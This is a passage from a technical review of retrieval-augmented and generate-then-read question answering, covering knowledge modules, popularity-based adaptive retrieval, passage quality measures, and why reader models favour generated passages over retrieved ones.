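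Ordinary document adapters each learn how to do the task, such as answering questions, as well as what the document says. When a system adds several together, the repeated task training builds up. To address this, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, first trained one shared adapter for the task, then trained each document's adapter on top of it, with a penalty for overlapping with the shared one. With this method, scores were often steadier as the number of documents rose from one to ten, although the benefit varied between datasets and models.

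Knowledge cards could be open to a similar objection, that some of the gain may come from having any extra text in the prompt. When Feng and colleagues added five cards to Codex one at a time, every card improved misinformation detection, although the Wikipedia and news cards helped most. A test with deliberately unrelated cards on the election questions would have shown how much of the gain came from extra text alone.

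### Memories for a whole subject

Adapters for single documents are much narrower than knowledge cards. Other recent modules cover a whole field, as the cards did. *Memory Decoder* (2025) describes a small model that runs beside the large one and helps to choose each word. The system mixes the two models' probabilities for the next token:

p = α · p_memory + (1 − α) · p_large

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the memory's influence. The same memory works with any large model that splits text into the same tokens. But the system needs access to the large model's probabilities, and it produces no passage for a person to check.

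*Memory Decoder at Scale* (July 2026) tested memories with 1.7 billion parameters, not much larger than a knowledge card. They raised the average score on biology, law and finance by more than 9 points for Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *FlexOlmo* (2025) combines separately trained specialists as parts of a single model. Adding experts in mathematics and code gave better results than training one ordinary model with the same amount of computation.

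Another option is to train the whole large model on a document collection, though knowledge added this way can't be removed as easily as a card. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, did this in three stages. They trained the model to reproduce the documents, trained it to answer questions about them, and then merged it with the original model to restore general abilities that the training had damaged. On one collection, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters trained this way answered 50.5% of questions correctly without retrieval, compared with 42.4% when trained only on questions and answers.

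Gains on general factual questions have been smaller than in specialist fields. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) trained a memory with 1.5 billion parameters to adjust Mistral 7B's predictions. During training, Mistral read retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the memory learned how those passages changed Mistral's predictions. On 38,627 questions from five datasets, including NQ and TriviaQA, the memory corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right answers wrong, a net gain of 0.84 percentage points. In the same test, Memory Decoder corrected 124 answers and made 138 wrong.

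## Where generated passages fail, and whether their errors matter (2023–2025)

A generate-then-read system may fail to identify which questions its generator can handle, and its reader may treat a false sentence as true.

### Rare subjects

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a dataset called PopQA to find out which facts models remember. NQ was of little use for this because most of its questions are about well-known subjects. The researchers instead drew facts at random from Wikidata, each linking a subject to an answer through one of 16 relationships, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. They used templates to turn these facts into about 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. A response counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere, which is more lenient than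 EM.

Ten models answered the questions without passages, and accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost every type of relationship asked about. GPT-3 got about 35% of all the questions right. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, its davinci-003 version got 19%, a model with 20 billion parameters got 16% and one with 6 billion got 15%. Larger models did better mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month.

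Few subjects are that popular. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 of the roughly 41,000 rivers with an English Wikipedia page drew a third of the views. It also counted 3,293 non-unique names among these rivers, and Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. This ambiguity could explain part of the drop on PopQA. Its questions identify a subject only by name, so a model may answer correctly about a better-known namesake.

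Even the 19% probably overstates what models remember about rare subjects, because some answers are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a colour.

Models' wrong guesses are often familiar names, as when BERT ranked Rome above Florence. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that 40% to 70% of the entities in wrong answers were more popular than the correct one.

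That range is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half would be more popular by chance if right and wrong answers came from the same pool.

### Searching only when the subject is rare

Mallen and colleagues then gave the models one paragraph from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With Contriever as the retriever, davinci-003's accuracy rose by 7 points. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did better with Contriever than GPT-3 did without retrieval. The gains came from the less popular subjects, while on popular ones GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval.

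The table divides the questions by whether davinci-003 answered correctly with and without Contriever's passage. The figures in brackets show how often the passage contained an accepted answer.

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% of questions (83%) | 10% (14%) |
| Wrong without it | 17% (88%) | 49% (11%) |

The model answered 10% of the questions correctly without the passage but incorrectly with it, nearly always because the search had found the wrong text. Using the passage only when it helped would have scored 51%, compared with 41% for always using it and 34% for never using it.

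GenRead made little or no difference to the smaller models but improved GPT-3 considerably, especially davinci-003. It still scored poorly on rare subjects, as expected of a method that adds no facts. It was also slow, taking 70 seconds per question with the 20-billion-parameter model.

Based on these results, the paper proposes Adaptive Retrieval, which searches if the subject's popularity is below a threshold and otherwise relies on the model's memory. Each relationship has its own threshold, set to give the highest accuracy on a separate group of questions. The best combination used Contriever below the threshold and GenRead above it, and scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

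The rule helped large models most. Small ones used retrieval for nearly every question, while davinci-003 used it for only 40% when BM25 was the retriever. Skipping retrieval for the rest shortened the prompts and cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. On EntityQuestions, a dataset with few popular subjects, the rule saved 15% of the cost but did not improve accuracy.

PopQA suits this rule unusually well because every question comes with a link to its subject and a known relationship, both of which a system answering ordinary questions would have to identify. Popularity is also only a rough guide to which facts a model can recall, since many facts about famous people are obscure.

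### Six measures of a passage

Popularity helps predict whether a model knows a fact, but not how much an error in its passage affects the answer. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Factuality*, studied this with a framework called CONNER, which scores passages on six measures:

- **Factuality** is whether outside evidence supports the passage.
- **Relevance** is how well it matches the question, according to a ranking model trained on Bing searches.
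- **Coherence** covers how natural each sentence is and how well the sentences fit together.
- **Informativeness** is how unexpected the text is to an older language model.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the passage improves the reader's prediction of the correct answer, compared with irrelevant passages.
- **Validity** is whether the reader's answer agrees in meaning with the accepted one.

A wrong answer can score higher on informativeness than the right one. If the question is about the capital of the United States, for example, "Chicago" scores higher than "Washington" because it is more surprising.

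To score factuality, the system splits the passage into sentences and searches for evidence on each. A natural language inference (NLI) model then estimates the probabilities that a piece of evidence supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The formula is

factuality = min_i max_j NLI(s_i, e_ij)

where s_i is a sentence and e_ij is a piece of evidence found for it. The system takes the strongest support for each sentence, then the score of the least-supported sentence. One false sentence can therefore give the whole passage a low score, even if it has nothing to do with the question. The framework also allows an average over sentences in place of the minimum.

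Helpfulness compares the reader's loss, which is lower when the correct answer seems more probable:

helpfulness = max(0, 1 − loss with the passage / average loss with irrelevant passages)

A passage that is no better than an irrelevant one scores zero.

Chen and colleagues tested 500 NQ questions, with Meta's LLaMA as the reader. The generators were LLaMA itself, Google's FLAN-T5 and a model the paper calls ChatGPT, although its appendix gives the version as davinci-003. These are the results without examples in the generator's prompt:

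| Source of the passage | Supported (%) | Unverified (%) | Contradicted (%) | Relevance | Helpfulness | Validity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 97.78 | 2.23 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 36.86 |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.40 | 27.80 | 13.80 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 32.47 |
| LLaMA | 94.20 | 4.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 42.00 |
| ChatGPT | 83.63 | 13.60 | 2.77 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 43.35 |

ChatGPT's passages were less factual than DPR's but led to better answers. Chen and colleagues concluded from results like these that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes.

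Three passages illustrate this. LLaMA's passage correctly named Billy Hill as the writer of the song "The Glory of Love" but made mistakes about its recordings, and the reader still answered correctly. FLAN-T5's passage named Irving Berlin instead, and the reader repeated the error. For a question about acid rain, DPR retrieved an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the reader answered "icy rain".

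### Errors in side facts and errors in the answer

In the song examples, a wrong recording date is an error in a side fact, but a wrong songwriter is an error in the answer, and average scores hide this difference. GenRead's false claim about Will Byers's death was also an error in the answer. Suppose 15 of 100 passages contain a false sentence, but only three give a false answer. A reader that repeats those three answers loses at most three points of accuracy, so the average barely changes even though every false answer misled the reader.

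Chen and colleagues' own correlations also complicate their conclusion. They used Somers' D, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how well one ranking predicts another, to compare each property of a passage with the validity of the answer:

| Source of the passage | Factuality and validity | Relevance and validity |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT | 0.22 | 0.13 |
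| FLAN-T5 | 0.23 | −0.16 |

For every generator, factuality predicted a valid answer better than relevance did, and coherence was the weakest predictor. Relevance was the better predictor only for DPR, whose retrieved passages were almost all factual, so factuality varied too little to predict much. These correlations are all weak, but they suggest that errors matter in generated text and that irrelevance is mainly a problem with retrieved text.

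FLAN-T5's helpfulness score was zero only because Chen and colleagues replaced negative scores with zero. In an appendix, they removed that rule, and the score fell to −0.146. By this measure, unreliable passages were worse than irrelevant ones, since the reader's loss was about 15% higher with FLAN-T5's passages than with random ones.

When given FLAN-T5's passages, the reader nevertheless answered about a third of the questions validly. Many of those answers probably came from LLaMA's training rather than the passages. A reader that learned the answer in training can still give it despite a false passage, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how often false passages would mislead a reader that didn't.

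DPR's factuality score of 97.78% also mainly reflects Wikipedia's consistency with itself, because DPR's passages come from Wikipedia, as did most of the evidence used to check them. DPR was also a weak baseline by 2023. On a set of Wikipedia-based conversations, its relevance score was only 0.09 because it had learned to match passages to questions rather than to conversation. A better retriever could raise relevance without making the text less factual.

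Side errors may do little damage partly because they don't necessarily spread. In an experiment in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), researchers put a false first sentence into model-written biographies, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The change lowered the accuracy of the first sentence by 14.13% but that of the second by only 0.5%. However, later facts about an actor's career rarely depend on his birthday, whereas a passage that starts with the wrong songwriter might go on to describe that person's life.

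These studies do not show what a reader does when the answer itself is false. Researchers tested this directly in 2024 by giving readers conflicting passages.

### Medical questions with the options in view

The strongest later result for generated passages comes from medicine. *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (Frisoni, Cocchieri et al., 2024) presented MedGENIE, a generate-then-read system for multiple-choice medical exams. Its generator, PMC-LLaMA, is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 4.8 million academic papers and 30,000 medical books. For each question, it writes five passages of about 200 words. The paper compared these with passages retrieved from MedWiki, a collection of medical Wikipedia articles.

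| Reader | Passages | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 36.9 | 35.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Retrieved | 37.2 | 37.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Generated | 52.6 | 44.8 | 58.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 49.3 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | Retrieved | 50.5 | 47.0 | 66.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | Generated | 59.7 | 51.0 | 66.1 |

Generated passages won five of the six comparisons, some by a wide margin. But the generator had the answer options when it wrote three of the five passages. It had also been trained on questions and answers from the MedQA and MedMCQA training sets, though not on writing background passages.

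When a model sees the answer options, the passage it generates can amount to an answer with an explanation. For a question about where the brain generates the rhythm of breathing, PMC-LLaMA's passage names the pre-Bötzinger complex, the correct option, and then explains why the other three are wrong. Frisoni and colleagues removed phrases that openly guessed an answer, but a reader could still follow an argument like this one without weighing any evidence. MedWiki's creators had also used the options to retrieve articles, but no encyclopedia article compares the four choices of a particular exam question.

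Frisoni and colleagues report no results with only the two passages written without the options, and they didn't test PMC-LLaMA 13B as a reader because its 2,000-token context window was too short. Without these tests, it is unclear whether the readers learned from the passages or just adopted the generator's choice.

The benefit of generated passages depended on the reader model's existing knowledge. Llama 2 gained 11.7 points on average over using no passage, while the newer Llama 3 8B gained only 0.7 and lost 0.9 on MMLU. VOD, a specialised retrieval system with 220 million parameters, also outscored a MedGENIE reader of similar size on MedMCQA, 58.3 to 52.1.

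Frisoni and colleagues report two further signs of quality, but neither shows that the passages were true. A ranking model put a generated passage first for 91% to 98% of questions, which is unsurprising for text written to fit the question. GPT-4 also rated generated passages as supporting the correct answer more often than retrieved ones. A passage can support the correct answer and still contain false medical claims, and the researchers warn that experts should check the output before any real use.

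### The 2025 comparison

*From Retrieval to Generation* (Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) used the same three datasets as GenRead, with newer readers and more retrievers. The table shows EM for an 8-billion-parameter Llama reader with no task-specific training. MSS-DPR is DPR with additional pre-training.

| Passages | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.90 | 42.10 |
| DPR | 28.08 | 45.88 |
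| MSS-DPR | 28.17 | 47.69 |
| Generated | 24.68 | 52.23 |
| DPR, then generated | 28.94 | 54.41 |

As in 2022, retrieval with a trained retriever scored higher than generation on NQ, generation scored higher on TriviaQA, and combining the two methods scored highest, though by less than a point on NQ.

Some of the paper's other scores look like copying errors. For instance, Gemma 2 9B has the same TriviaQA score, 50.93, with four retrievers, even though the retrievers differ greatly in how often they find the answer. Several WebQ scores for the Llama reader repeat a number from the next column. The paper's averages and comparisons across readers are therefore unreliable.

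The comparison is also a weak test of 2025 generators. GenRead's recall@10 is 71.2% on NQ and 82.9% on TriviaQA, almost identical to the original results, so Abdallah and colleagues probably reused passages from 2022. MSS-DPR reached 77.5% on NQ and 79.2% on TriviaQA with ten passages, and 88.1% and 86.6% with a hundred. On TriviaQA, GenRead's ten passages therefore beat MSS-DPR's ten but not its hundred.

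A Llama 2 reader with 7 billion parameters, trained on both retrieved and generated passages, scored 57.4 on NQ and 75.7 on TriviaQA. On WebQ it scored 53.6, slightly less than GenRead's smaller reader scored with generated passages alone. The paper doesn't report results for the same reader trained on only one kind of passage, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from mixing sources rather than from a larger reader.

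Generated text helped less in two other tasks. In document search, a combination of BM25, generated text and a GPT-based reranker raised the average nDCG@10 from 43.4 to 52.6. The reranker reached 49.4 without generated text, so it accounts for most of the gain. In predicting the text of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 29.6 with retrieved text and about 40 with generated text (lower is better). The retrieved text also came from Wikipedia, so its wording was closer to that of the articles.

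### Which questions suit which source

Retrieval has its clearest advantage on rare subjects, provided the search works. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested small models on 2,000 of PopQA's most obscure facts, excluding those that are easy to guess. With a clean index of single sentences, BM25's top result contained the answer for 98% of questions, and the model answered 97% correctly. When the researchers instead added the facts to the models' weights, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 82% correctly and one with 4 billion answered 90%, so a small model can evidently hold obscure facts if it has trained on them enough. Retrieval fell behind when the index held larger chunks of text, as the indexes of many working systems do, so its advantage depends on how well the collection is prepared.

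Retrieval also suits questions whose answers change, as the tests in *Atlas* showed. In languages with less training text, it may be needed even for popular subjects. In *From Facts to Folklore* (2025), six models answered questions about Bengali terms more accurately with supporting text at every level of popularity, so a popularity threshold that works for English would have skipped searches that helped.

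Generation works best on widely known facts, such as those in TriviaQA, and when the generator has much more knowledge than the reader model. It also has an advantage when a question requires comparing several options in one place, as in the medical exams.

Popularity may be a poorer guide to newer models' errors. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision, the share of a model's statements that were correct, and recall, the share of known facts that it stated, for 600 subjects. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both, while Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed near 0.09. Relying on a model's memory whenever the subject is popular would therefore miss the errors GPT-5.4 makes about those subjects.

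## Why answering models believe wrong generated passages (2024)

A false side detail in a passage may do little harm, as the CONNER results suggested, but the answering model often repeats a false answer. One likely reason is that a generated passage doesn't show how unsure the generator was.

### How writing a passage hides doubt

A real quiz question asks which city was Pakistan's capital between 1959 and 1967, while the country was building Islamabad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Karachi a probability of 0.45, Rawalpindi (the accepted answer) 0.35 and Lahore 0.20. When the model writes a background passage, it has to name one city. It will probably name Karachi and, because it is writing in the style of an encyclopedia, it won't add that Rawalpindi was almost as likely.

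The reader sees only the finished text. Suppose it treats the passage as an independent source that names the right city 95% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 2.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Karachi becomes

(0.45 × 0.95) / (0.45 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.025 + 0.20 × 0.025) ≈ 0.97

It should have stayed at 0.45. That figure already reflects everything in the model's weights, and the passage comes from the same weights.

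If the generated passage is the only one, the overconfidence doesn't change the answer, because Karachi was already the model's first choice. It does harm when a retrieved passage names Rawalpindi. If the reader has only the retrieved passage, the same rule gives Rawalpindi a probability of 0.95. If it has both passages and treats them as equally reliable, Karachi gets 0.56 and Rawalpindi 0.43. The model's guess counts twice, once in its initial probabilities and once as a passage, so it outweighs the retrieved passage, which is the only new evidence.

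Language models don't explicitly apply Bayes' rule, but their uncertainty fades quickly as they write. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the entropy of open models, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy rose at the first unsupported claim in a response and fell by half within one token. The model's disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve, so it soon looked confident while its text was still doubtful.

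### Errors that lead to more errors

After committing to a wrong answer, a model may invent support for it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is a given number prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? (Always no.)
- Does a list of 12 flights contain a route between two given cities? (Always no.)

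These questions take several steps to work out, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then explained their answer. ChatGPT got 39.9% right and GPT-4 only 16.6%. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

In new conversations, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had made in support of its wrong answers, and ChatGPT rejected about two thirds. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations, since the models produced them to stay consistent with an earlier mistake rather than from a lack of knowledge.

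A habit of answering "no" could explain GPT-4's results on the prime number questions, which weakens them as evidence. GPT-4 wrongly answered "no" to most of the original questions, and "no" was also the correct answer to every check of a false factor. The habit can't explain the results on the flight questions, where GPT-4 usually answered "yes" at first and then rejected 94% of its own invented connections.

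Asking GPT-4 to think step by step before answering cut its error rate from 83.4% to 3.9%. This made early mistakes less likely but did not help the model recover from them. Of the 58 wrong answers that remained, 55 contained a claim that GPT-4 could recognise as false when checking it separately.

Errors can build up in the same way within a generated passage. Chakrabarti found that a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. This ratio rose with model size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, although the larger models made fewer errors overall. Part of the effect could come from subjects that a model knows badly throughout, but it also appeared in responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

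Generate-then-read systems have one advantage over the models in these experiments, because the reader often receives the passage in a new prompt, which may make errors easier to notice. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), by Tsui, reports that models often miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from outside. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) puts this blind spot at an average of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. However, GenRead prompts the reader only to answer from the passage, not to check whether it is true.

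### When a passage contradicts the reader's memory

Earlier research had suggested that answering models stick to the answers they learned in training when a passage contradicts them. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that this depended on how researchers made the contradicting passage. The usual method only replaced one name with another, so one passage called London the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument. Given that passage, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C."

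Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a new passage around a different answer. They tested eight models, mainly on PopQA questions, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question from memory and writes a passage supporting its answer.
2. ChatGPT writes a coherent passage supporting another answer of the same type.
3. A separate model checks that each passage supports its answer. The researchers also drop questions on which the model changes its answer after reading its own passage.
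4. The model reads one or more of these passages and chooses between its original answer, the other answer and "uncertain".

The contradicting passage is sometimes true. One model's answer from memory gave the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, while the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

The measure is the memorization ratio, f_m / (f_m + f_c), where f_m is how often the model gives its original answer and f_c how often it gives the contradicting one. To vary the number of passages on each side, the researchers also used human-written text from Wikipedia and generated more passages. These are the ratios on PopQA, in percent:

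| Passages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against the original answer | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| One for, two against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
| One for, one against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| Two for, one against | 86.2 | 91.0 | 83.7 |

When every passage contradicted them, the models nearly always gave up their original answer. Xie and colleagues report a strong confirmation bias in models given evidence on both sides. This fits GPT-4, whose ratio reached 80% for the most popular subjects, but ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer more often than its own. Across all eight models, the ratio with one passage on each side ranged from 43% to 65%, fairly close to an even split.

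The order of the passages also mattered for some models. Llama 2 7B kept its original answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

### One passage from each source

Xie and colleagues compared passages by the answer they supported, not by who had written them. Hybrid systems also have to choose between generated and retrieved text, which is what Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested. They selected questions for which one source led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one:

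1. For each of 12,367 NQ and 20,150 TriviaQA questions, Contriever finds one Wikipedia passage and a language model writes another with a GenRead-style prompt.
2. The reader answers the question from each passage separately. The researchers keep the question only if each answer appears in the passage it came from, which makes it likely that the reader took it from there.
3. They then keep only questions for which exactly one of the two answers is correct by EM.
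4. The reader receives both passages in random order, and its answer shows which one it followed.

Length could have affected the models' choice between generated and retrieved passages, since GenRead's prompt often produced more than 250 words and retrieved passages had only about 100. Tan and colleagues therefore specified a length in the prompt. GPT-4 followed this instruction well, but for the other models they tried several target lengths and used the one that produced passages closest in length to the retrieved ones. This brought the average difference in length below 3%.

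In the main test, the same model wrote the generated passage and then read both that passage and the retrieved one. The table shows exact match (EM) scores, grouped by which passage led to the right answer.

| Model | NQ, generated right | NQ, retrieved right | TriviaQA, generated right | TriviaQA, retrieved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34 | 17.69 | 94.57 | 19.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.85 | 14.94 | 94.14 | 18.52 |
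| Llama 2 13B | 90.22 | 18.64 | 92.12 | 20.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.77 | 21.51 | 81.17 | 22.16 |

The researchers chose only questions that each model answered correctly when given just the right passage, so each model would have scored 100 in every column without the wrong passage. Adding a wrong generated passage therefore made GPT-4 miss 82% of the NQ questions it could answer from the retrieved passage.

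To measure the preference itself, Tan and colleagues defined

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

where ρ_gen is the share of final answers that match the answer from the generated passage alone, and ρ_ret is the same for the retrieved passage. The measure runs from −1, when the reader always follows retrieval, to 1, when it always follows generation. If the retrieved passage is right, the ideal is −1. On those NQ questions, GPT-4 gave the generated passage's answer 73.8% of the time and the retrieved passage's 17.4%, so its DiffGR was 0.62, or about four to one for the wrong source.

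The order of the passages had a limited effect. With GPT-3.5 on NQ, DiffGR was 0.70 when the generated passage came first and 0.67 when it came second. On TriviaQA the difference was larger, 0.68 against 0.56. Poor retrieval did not explain the preference for generated passages either, since Llama 2 7B had a DiffGR of 0.50 with Contriever's passages and 0.47 with passages that people had marked as containing the answer.

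### Three possible causes

**Agreement with memory.** An answering model might prefer a generated passage because it repeats the answer the model would have given anyway. To test this, Tan and colleagues asked each model the questions without any passage, and kept only those where the answers from memory, the generated passage and the retrieved passage all differed. Among the NQ questions with a correct retrieved passage, 457 met this condition for GPT-3.5. It gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the retrieved passage's 12.9% and its answer from memory 0.9%. DiffGR was 0.68, compared with 0.66 before the selection.

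The preference therefore doesn't require the generated passage to match the model's answer from memory. Tan and colleagues reject such agreement as the main cause, but it could still have some influence. The selection also removed questions on which the model's answer from memory matched the retrieved passage, so two opposite effects may have cancelled out. A model can give substantial probability to an answer that isn't its first choice, as with Rawalpindi in the invented example, and the passage it generates may name that answer.

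Generated passages tend to repeat the question's wording. Tan and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They compared the question with each sentence of a passage and took the highest score. In the TriviaQA cases where the retrieved passage was right, the average was 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones.

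They then calculated the difference for each question as

Δsim = (sim(q, d_gen) − sim(q, d_ret)) / (sim(q, d_gen) + sim(q, d_ret))

and sorted the questions into five equal groups. In general, the larger the difference, the more the readers favoured the generated passage. For the Pakistan question, GPT-3.5's passage repeated the dates and the word "capital" and named Karachi, with a similarity of 0.47. The Wikipedia passage explained that the capital had moved temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 1960s and then to Islamabad, with a similarity of 0.16. GPT-3.5 answered "Karachi".

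This is a correlation, and the wording may not be the cause. A passage that resembles the question usually also states its answer more plainly. With the Wikipedia passage, the reader has to work out which city fits the dates. Tan and colleagues tried to get models to write passages that answered the question without resembling it, but found this difficult.

**Completeness.** Retrieval systems usually cut articles into blocks of equal length, so a passage can begin or end in the middle of a thought. A generated passage is normally complete. To remove this advantage, the researchers had models write longer passages, then cut them to the length of the retrieved ones, either at the end of a sentence or at any word. The table shows DiffGR for cases where the retrieved passage was right.

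| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, NQ | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, NQ | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Cut at any word | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Broken sentences made almost no difference, but losing the rest of the passage did. GPT-3.5's preference for the generated passage fell from about 7:1 to 3:1 on NQ but barely changed on TriviaQA. The cut passages were new texts from a different prompt, not shortened copies of the complete ones, so they could have differed in other ways. Tan and colleagues kept only questions for which the three versions were about equally similar to the question, and this matching worked well for GPT-3.5 on NQ. They didn't test the more practical change of giving answering models complete retrieved passages.

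The answering models still preferred the generated passage after the cuts, so completeness can explain only part of the effect. Xie and colleagues' test of passage order also suggests that the writing matters. Language models wrote both passages in that test, so the two were probably similar in style and directness. When the order was random, the four models tested kept their original answer on PopQA 43% to 62% of the time, fairly close to an even split.

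### How often was the generated passage right?

A preference for generated passages is not necessarily a mistake, because it depends on how often they are right. On NQ, GPT-4 had 1,120 questions with a right generated passage and 763 with a right retrieved one. A reader that always followed the generated passage would score

1,120 / (1,120 + 763) ≈ 59.5%

Weighting GPT-4's two scores by the number of questions gives its actual result:

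(0.9134 × 1,120 + 0.1769 × 763) / 1,883 ≈ 61.5%

GPT-4 therefore did two points better than the simple rule. It got 135 questions right when the retrieved passage was right, but missed 97 when the generated one was. The same calculation for all four models on NQ gives:

| Model | Generated right | Retrieved right | Score from always following generation | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,120 | 763 | 59.5 | 61.5 |
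| GPT-3.5 | 1,337 | 857 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,441 | 1,336 | 51.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,423 | 1,381 | 50.7 | 46.5 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 73.1% and the rule would have scored 71.5%. So preferring generated text was sensible on average for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but the models were poor at telling when to make an exception. GPT-4 gave the generated passage's answer 91% of the time when that answer was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong.

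The preference for generated passages is much harder to justify when a weak model writes for a strong one, as in the knowledge card system. With Llama 2 7B as the generator and GPT-4 as the reader, the generated passage was right for 600 NQ questions and the retrieved one for 1,627. Always following the generated passage would give the right answer to only 27% of these questions. In 545 of the cases where the retrieved passage was right, GPT-4's answer from memory and the answers in the two passages all differed. GPT-4 still chose the generated passage's answer 62% of the time and the retrieved one's 26%. It apparently didn't adjust for this generator being less reliable, and the setup didn't identify which model had written the text. Methods for combining the two sources are designed to judge which is more reliable for each question.

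Tan and colleagues' scores don't measure how often hybrid systems fail, because the test covers only selected conflicts, about a fifth of the questions. It leaves out questions for which both passages led to a right answer or both to a wrong one. Each source also supplied only one passage, whereas real systems often read ten or more, and Xie and colleagues found that readers tend to favor the answer most passages support. The models date from 2023 and were not trained for this task. A reader trained on both kinds of passage, like the one in GenRead's merged system, can learn how much to rely on each.

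Some generated passages that the test counts as wrong were probably right, because NQ's accepted answers and EM have known problems. This would overstate how often the readers relied on wrong passages. These errors probably aren't the main explanation, because the results were similar on TriviaQA, where the problems are smaller.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

Tan and colleagues also had models read passages generated by other models. The models still preferred generated text, but usually more strongly when it was their own. The exception was Llama 2 7B, whose preference was strongest for passages by the larger Llama 2 13B.

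Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found little sign that models prefer their own text when the content is the same. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite human passages from NQ and MS MARCO, then asked each model which of two passages it had used to answer. Both models were roughly neutral between their own versions and the originals, although Llama leaned towards the human text.

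When Chen and colleagues paired a true human passage with a model's own rewrite containing a false answer, GPT-3.5 followed the human passage 70% of the time on NQ and Llama 81%. This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, whose GPT-3.5 reader followed the right retrieved passage only about 15% of the time. But the two passages in the first test came from the same human original, so the false one was no more direct. Chen and colleagues had also inserted the false answer, while Tan and colleagues used the generator's own mistakes, which a reader from the same model is less likely to recognise.

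A smaller test by Chen and colleagues, with 100 passages per dataset, supports this explanation. When a model wrote a passage specifically for a question and its correct answer, GPT-3.5 preferred that passage 86% of the time on NQ and 75% on MS MARCO. The effect is not universal, since Llama preferred it only 38% of the time on NQ and 57% on MS MARCO.

In October 2026, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated a general liking for model-written text from a liking for one's own. The main data came from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, academic papers and films. The same five models had written the descriptions. Żatuchin modelled the share of choices as

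y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + e_ij

where y_ij is how often model j chose text by model i over human text, μ is the overall level, a_i is how appealing model i's text is to everyone, b_j is how much model j likes model-written text in general, and e_ij is what remains. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text, so γ is the extra preference for one's own writing.

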